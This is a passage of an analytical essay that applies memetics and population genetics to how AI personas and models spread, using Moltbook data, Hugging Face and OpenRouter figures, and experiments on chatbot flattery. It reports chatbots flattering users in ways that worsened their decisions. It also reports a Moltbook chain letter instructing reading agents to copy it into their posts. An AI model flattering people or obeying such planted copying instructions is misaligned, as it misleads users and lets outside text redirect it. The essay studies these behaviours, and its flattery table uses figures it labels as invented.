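Researchers could separate the two explanations with the test Sperber's star suggests. They could change an arbitrary detail in a seed, such as the name of a symbol, and check whether it appears in the personas and in the new seeds those personas write. Lopez tried something related by giving several models, without context, a message made of emoji and mathematical signs. Their interpretations shared a vague theme of freedom and community but little else, and one response was that the message meant nothing. Lopez concluded that the message conveyed some meaning, but not accurately.

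One critic compared the essay to an account of Christianity as a strange kind of text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. The critic argued that nobody could predict how infectious a text would be without knowing why people choose to pass it on. Another reader replied that personas that claim to be conscious and to deserve rights will spread better whether or not the claims are true. The critic answered that this prediction relies on the psychology of how people react to such claims. Kronfeldner had made the same objection to memetics, and it applies here too. The prediction is still useful, because researchers could test it by giving people seeds with and without such claims and counting how many they share.

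*Persona Parasitology*, a longer reply, defines the parasite as a pattern of information that can live in both people and models, and treats the persona as only a symptom. That makes the unit harder to observe, since a researcher can count seeds and personas but has to infer the pattern behind them. The definition also affects the count. If 1,000 people paste one seed, half of them get a persona and nobody writes a new seed, the seed has been copied 1,000 times but the persona has left no descendants.

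The reply makes predictions that could fail, which memeticists seldom did. It predicts that personas that depend on a long relationship with one user will do less harm than those that spread through public posts. It also predicts that distinct types will develop for each route of spread, and says that if personas still look uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against the theory. Testing these predictions would require a sample of personas sorted by how they spread, which neither essay has. *Persona Parasitology* also concedes that the texts can be mixed freely, so a "strain" may not stay distinct as a biological lineage does. Reddit posts are dated, so someone could look for chains in which one seed led to another, but Lopez's evidence is a collection of cases read by hand.

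### Moltbook

Moltbook, a site that opened in January 2026, offers a larger record. It resembles Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and comments, and people are supposed to only watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Popularity was very unequal, as it is on human sites. Neutral copying also produces that pattern, so the inequality doesn't show that agents prefer some ideas to others.

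Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34% of messages in the site's first three and a half days were exact duplicates. One text appeared 2,623 times, and a cryptocurrency advertisement appeared 2,050 times. Distinct messages had little in common, and only 0.2% of random pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. Holtz concluded that agents copied popular texts word for word and did not adapt them.

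If that is right, Moltbook's texts are copied perfectly, like weights files, and do not vary. But comparing random pairs is a weak test, because a single family of variants that made up 4.5% of the distinct messages would produce all of those similar pairs. To look for adaptation, a researcher would have to group similar texts and follow each group over time, as Adamic and colleagues did on Facebook.

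An exact duplicate also does not necessarily mean that one agent copied another, because one program can post the same advertisement thousands of times. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name. Several of the screenshots that made the site famous came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

Studies disagree on whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model or its initial prompt. New phrases kept appearing and old ones disappearing, but the average content of the site soon stabilized. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes what looks like a culture but consists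 of barely connected posts in a common style. By contrast, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and came to follow the norms of particular communities.

A shared model could explain why agents across the site sound alike, but it can't easily explain norms that differ between communities. Those norms may differ because people sent different kinds of agents to different communities, just as the students in Tamariz and colleagues' survey grew up in different religious clusters. Randomly assigning identical agents to two communities would show whether they pick up the local habits.

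The clearest test of a lineage came from a chain letter traced in *Mind Viruses* (2026). The post contained a request for any agent reading it to write about daily life with its human in m/askmoltys, a section of the site, and to add the full invitation to all its future posts so that others would find it. Unlike most cultural items, the text included explicit instructions for its own copying, and every post had a time and an author.

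Seven accounts, which posted at the same steady rate and probably belonged to one person, produced most of the activity. Some other agents followed the instructions, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did. *Mind Viruses* found no evidence that any agent had picked up the request from an agent that was itself passing it on. The request had the copying mechanism that Edmonds asked for, but its lineages were one copy long, while some of the texts that people pasted on Facebook went through ten or more copies in a row.

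## Measuring fitness among AI systems

Memeticists often called an idea fit because it had spread. To avoid the same circular reasoning, anyone who says that a trait helps AI systems spread has to measure the trait and the spread separately. Spread seems easier to measure. Hugging Face publishes how often people download each model and which other models derive from it. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests from apps to many companies' models, records how much text each model handles.

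### Counts that disagree

Which model has done best depends on what one counts. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in 2025 detects explicit images. The model with the most children, meaning models derived from it, was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A filter can be useful without modification, but many people want to teach an image generator a new style.

The counts also conflict for language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models. Its figures for three well-known families follow.

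| Count | Qwen (Alibaba) | Llama (Meta) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads up to March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million | About 128 million (January) |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% | 20% at most |
| Share of text handled by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Under 31% | None in the top ten | 31% |

Llama has almost four times DeepSeek's downloads, but by August 2025 it had dropped out of OpenRouter's figures, which cover only the ten most used open models each month. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that handled 27% of the text in those figures a month later, although few people had downloaded it. Lambert and Brand say the different measures of use all show the same trend, which is true of the shift from American to Chinese models but not of individual model families.

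Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Small models have an advantage in downloads that has little to do with quality, because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing software. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

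Correcting for such effects can reverse a ranking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old. By that count, DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025 and Qwen's had 4.6%, although Qwen was far ahead in Lambert and Brand's totals. Part of the difference may come from repackaged copies of Qwen models, whose downloads this ranking credits to whoever repackaged them.

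Other measures of popularity correlate only loosely with downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.36 between downloads and likes across 66,909 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.24% of 2.56 million models appear in the public apps and demos on Hugging Face. Among models in the top quarter for downloads or likes, 81% of those with many derivatives appear in these apps and demos, compared with 6% of those with no derivatives.

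OpenRouter measures use more directly, but its customers are unusual. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that a disproportionate share of OpenRouter's traffic comes from apps for programming and for chatting with invented characters.

Revenue gives yet another ranking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites an estimate that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. By those figures, closed models earn nearly five times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. The gap between two closed models can be wider. In *State of AI* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15. Customers also used the Claude model more, so they spent at least 13 times as much on it.

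Closed models have no public downloads or derivatives, so the counts researchers can get most easily leave out the systems that earn the most money.

A model's time in service would be the counterpart of an animal's lifespan. A company can withdraw a closed model in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025 before bringing it back, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Wang and colleagues found that new apps increasingly use models that are one to three years old. Some of those models may still be the best for the job, and others may remain in use because developers are used to them.

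The right measure of fitness depends on how the trait is passed on. If a fault is in a model's weights, models derived from it inherit the fault, so those are the descendants to count. If a company keeps a style of answering because it earns money, revenue is a better guide to whether the next model will have it. A study that measures a trait in one set of models and uses whatever measure of success is available may not be measuring selection on that trait.

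### A fitness that describes its own growth

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, put a number on fitness. They borrowed an equation that other researchers had used for citations of scientific papers, and applied it to the number of fine-tuned versions a base model has t months after release:

c(t) = e^(λΦ) − 1

Φ rises from 0 to 1 over time. One number, "immediacy", sets how soon the growth comes, and another, "longevity", sets how long it is spread out. Bhandari and colleagues call λ the model's "relative fitness" and say it represents the model's inherent influence compared with other models.

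Once Φ has reached 1, the total number of fine-tuned versions is e^λ − 1, so λ is just the eventual total on a logarithmic scale. A model that ends up with 100 versions has a λ of 4.6, and one that ends up with 1,000 has a λ of 6.9. It is therefore circular to say that the second model attracted more developers because its λ was higher. Pigliucci and Kronfeldner had already criticized the same circularity in memetics.

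The equation could still be useful for forecasting, because a researcher can estimate λ from a model's first weeks, predict the following months, and then test the prediction. From 20 days of downloads, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put the figure at 24.8 million in May 2026, about 16 months after the model's release. That is less than a fiftieth of the forecast. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the older data, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

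The estimates for fine-tuning are no more reliable. Bhandari and colleagues list the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions. The fit failed for 10 of them, and for another 10 it gave a λ above 30,000, which implies a total with more than 13,000 digits. Some less extreme values are also impossible. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small model, has a λ of 21.2, which implies that it will eventually have about 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. Wu and colleagues counted 2.67 million models of all kinds on the whole site in February 2026. Of the 40 fits that did not fail, 28 imply that a single model will eventually have more fine-tuned versions than that.

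Bhandari and colleagues say that the curve fits most models, and it may well match the data from the months they observed. But those months probably cover only the beginning of the curve. Many combinations of its three parameters can match the same early growth and lead to very different totals, so a λ estimated this way is a poor guide to how well the model will do.

Lambert and Brand use a more modest measure, dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same number of days after release. This removes the effects of age and size, two of the most common reasons one model has more downloads than another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days. The score still measures only success, and doesn't explain why GPT-OSS did so well.

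### A worked example with flattery

To apply the Price equation to AI models, a researcher needs each model's score for the trait, the number of its descendants, and the descendants' own scores. In the invented figures below, flattery is scored from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.15 in every descendant.

| Base model | Flattery | Number of derivatives | Flattery of its derivatives |
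|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 30 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.50 | 25 | 0.45 (over all 100 derivatives) |

The average of flattery score times number of derivatives is (2 + 8 + 18 + 32)/4 = 15. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, gives a covariance of 2.5, and dividing that by the average number of derivatives gives a selection term of 2.5/25 = 0.10. If the derivatives had kept their parents' scores, their average score would have been 0.60. Fine-tuning lowers that average by 0.15, so the average score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 even though the most flattering model has four times as many derivatives as the least flattering one.

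A company or regulator that looked only at the averages would see flattery declining and might not worry. But the average would go up if developers stopped training flattery out.

The covariance of 2.5 does not show that flattery caused the spread. Suppose the four models cost $4, $3, $2 and $1 to run for the same amount of text. Running cost then accounts for the derivatives exactly as well as flattery does, and the equation gives the same result whichever was responsible. Success could also have caused the flattery. A company with a popular model collects more ratings from users, and if it trains the model on those ratings, the model may become more flattering.

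A third possibility is luck, since there are so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so an irrelevant trait has a one in 24 chance of putting them in the same order as their derivative counts.

A developer could settle the question by releasing two versions of one model that differ only in how much they flatter, on the same day and with the same price and documentation. If both had 25 derivatives a year later, flattery would have made no difference, whatever the covariance among A, B, C and D.

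### Ten developers and two million models

Chance can also hide a real advantage. Suppose a variant has share p of a population of N, and people copy it more often than its rivals by a small fraction s. In each round of copying, selection raises its share by about s × p(1 − p), while random drift moves it up or down by about √(p(1 − p)/N).

Selection changes a variant's share in the same direction every round, while the changes from drift partly cancel. After 1/s rounds, selection has moved the share by about p(1 − p) and drift by about √(p(1 − p)/(sN)). If s is much smaller than 1/N, drift moves the share more than selection does, and whether the variant spreads depends mostly on chance. Geneticists therefore use 1/N as a rough threshold for when an advantage matters.

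A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that a variant with one carrier eventually replaces all the others:

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Size of population | Chance with no advantage | Chance with a 2% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00005% | 3.9% |

Among ten, a 2% advantage hardly changes the odds. Among two million, it makes success about 78,000 times as likely.

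Roughly ten companies develop the most advanced models, and they learn training methods from one another. If five of them use a method and each of the ten then copies a company chosen at random, the method's share typically moves by 16 percentage points in a single round. A method's advantage would have to be well over 10% before anyone could tell it from luck. This is only partly reassuring, because a bad method could spread through all ten companies by chance, even if selection doesn't favor it.

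A billion users make estimates of market share very precise, but there are still only ten companies to compare, and they differ in price, advertising, reputation and much else. If the two companies with the most flattering models also had the most users, any of those other differences could be the reason.

An open model needs an advantage of more than about 1% to stand out from chance, even though there are two million open models, which would put the threshold at 0.00005% if all of them were equally likely to be copied. The threshold is higher because most models have no descendants. Bhandari and colleagues report that 52 of the 4,121 models in their data were the parents of 80% of all fine-tuned models. The chance that two fine-tuned models picked at random have the same parent is therefore at least 0.8²/52, or 1.2%. In a population of N models copied at random, that chance is 1/N, so open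 models behave like a population of at most about 81.

That estimate assumes the concentration is due to chance. If the 52 models are popular because they are better, selection among them is strong and the population is effectively larger. To tell which is right, we need to know how concentrated the derivatives would be if people chose models without regard to quality.

### What a neutral baseline would require

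To apply the neutral model here, a researcher has to define random copying for a developer choosing a base model. One option is that each developer picks an existing derivative at random and starts from its base model. In a small share of cases, the developer would instead start from a model that nobody has used before.

Under this rule, models that are already popular attract more developers without being any better. Something similar happens on Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues point out that visitors can sort models by downloads or likes, which makes the models at the top easier to find. A baseline in which developers were equally likely to choose any of the two million models would be far too weak, because any popular model would seem to have an advantage.

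The baseline also has to count choices of a parent model rather than files. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a jump in Qwen's derivatives in June 2024 to spam. If one person uploads 1,000 versions of a model, counting that one choice as 1,000 would make drift look like strong selection.

Changes in market size matter too. *Demand for LLMs* studied the release of three models on OpenRouter and found that they differed in how much they drew use from existing models and how much they added to total use. The simple neutral model fixes the population size, N, so one variant can gain only if others lose. A model with a growing population, like the one Adamic and colleagues used for copied posts on Facebook, would be a better starting point for AI.

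With a random-copying baseline, researchers could compare models of the same age and popularity, with and without the trait, and check whether those with it gained derivatives or downloads faster than random copying predicts. Newberry and Plotkin could do this for first names because they had yearly records of how many babies received each one. Dated uploads provide a similar record for derivatives. Downloads are harder to track because Hugging Face shows only running totals, so researchers have to save the figures every day or get the history from the company.

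### Traits that go with adoption

Edmonds's requirement that success correlate over a long period with identifiable advantages has some support for AI models, mostly for ordinary traits.

Wu and colleagues looked for such traits in a February 2026 copy of the Hugging Face records. They measured 31 features of each model, such as its size, license and documentation length, and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median documentation length was 451 words for the popular models and 234 for the others. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program that used 26 of the features picked out the popular one 86% of the time. Documentation length was the most useful feature.

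Wu and colleagues do not say that longer documentation makes a model popular. Developers may add to it after users arrive and ask questions, and a large company can afford both good documentation and publicity. The study also provides little evidence about failures, because it left out models with fewer than two likes, which were 93% of those that had passed the earlier filters. Since it covers one date, it can't show the long-term link that Edmonds wanted.

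*State of AI* compared price with use across the models on OpenRouter, and found that a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, so people's preference for quality could hide much of the advantage of a lower price. A researcher would learn more from how the use of individual models changed after their prices changed.

Lambert and Brand's records cover several years and include a case where the supposed advantage came before the lead in downloads. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. This order is consistent with quality driving adoption, but it is a single event, and Alibaba was releasing Qwen models in many more sizes than its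 rivals, which could also have increased downloads.

Edmonds's requirement that the numbers agree with population genetics is harder to meet. As with the lawyers' contracts, the test is whether rates from one period predict the next, and Lambert and Brand's figures allow a rough version of it. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. With a constant advantage over everything else, the ratio of Qwen derivatives to all others would have grown by about 24% a month, and Qwen's share in May 2025 would have been about a quarter. Lambert and Brand put it at 40% or more.

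So Qwen's advantage was not constant. This is unsurprising, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, and each was in effect a new variant with its own fitness. A proper test would follow each release separately. Lambert's site, Interconnects, now provides suitable data. Its *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a dashboard of adoption figures that is updated daily. Someone could estimate growth rates for this month's models and check whether they predict next month's shares.

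### Harm to the people who choose

Documentation and low prices are good for users. The worrying claim is that harmful traits will also spread. Hendrycks, for example, warns that a system may succeed by telling people what they expect to hear. This claim about harmful traits resembles the memeticists' claim that memes get copied, in Blackmore's words, "regardless of the consequences" for people.

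The two claims differ in who does the copying. People who hold a meme also pass it on, but a chatbot's developer, rather than its users, decides what the next model will be like. A trait can therefore harm users and still be profitable for the developer, as nicotine is for cigarette companies, and explaining this does not require a theory of selfish replicators. Supporting the memeticists' stronger claim would require a trait that spread even though it benefited neither users nor developers, much as Hofhuis and Boudry argued that witch hunts spread without benefiting the people who carried them out.

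The claim about users is easier to test than anything in memetics. An experimenter can change one trait of a chatbot, randomly assign people to each version, and measure how many want to keep using it and how they fare. This is close to the comparison Edmonds could not make. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. Those who talked with a flattering chatbot also said they were less willing to repair a conflict than those whose chatbot was instructed to do the opposite. The claim requires both this preference and an effect on how people treat others, but the evidence for the preference is what people said about one exchange.

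*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

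In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They talked with an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and with one instructed to flatter more before others. Even the ordinary chatbot was flattering, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person already leaned toward, compared with 77% for the other chatbot.

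After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether the participant wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and they carried out the choice for some participants. About 65% said yes. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version, a difference that could be chance (p < 0.10). Participants also rated that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. By comparison, they were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

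The more flattering version was also worse for users. The ordinary chatbot made their decisions less extreme and, where there was a correct answer, more accurate, but the moderating effect almost disappeared with more flattery. In this experiment, then, what users wanted matched what was good for them, though only weakly.

These results are consistent if people prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral or challenging one, but don't want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already provides. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of flattery users like best. Selection would then keep flattery near that level instead of raising it without limit.

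The covariance in the Price equation can miss selection for an intermediate value of a trait. If three models with flattery scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have 10, 40 and 10 derivatives, the covariance is zero, even though developers strongly prefer the middle one. A researcher has to look at the whole relationship between flattery and the number of derivatives, not just at whether one rises with the other.

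Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave users more support than opposition. Flattery had not risen significantly since 2024 (p = 0.136), which is some evidence against the idea that competition is making models more flattering. But the comparison weights all models equally, however many users they have. The trend would also be flat if users favored flattery and developers kept training it out, as in the worked example.

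All of this evidence on what users want comes from short experiments, but the claim is about which models people keep using and which traits later models inherit. A company could test the claim by randomly assigning willing users to two versions of a model that differ only in flattery. It would have to record how many are still using each version after six months, and how those people's decisions and relationships have turned out. It would also need to show whether the next model learned from the version that kept more users. The company could then use the 60 messages to measure whether the new model had inherited the flattery.

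Outside researchers can't assign a company's users to different versions of a model, but they could upload matched pairs of open models and follow their derivatives for a year. This would show which version developers prefer to build on, but not how it affects users. The companies' own records are the best source for that, and they should include revenue. If the flattering version kept more users, left them worse off and earned more, the case would resemble nicotine. If it lost money and the company's next models still inherited the flattery, the memeticists' explanation would be worth considering.
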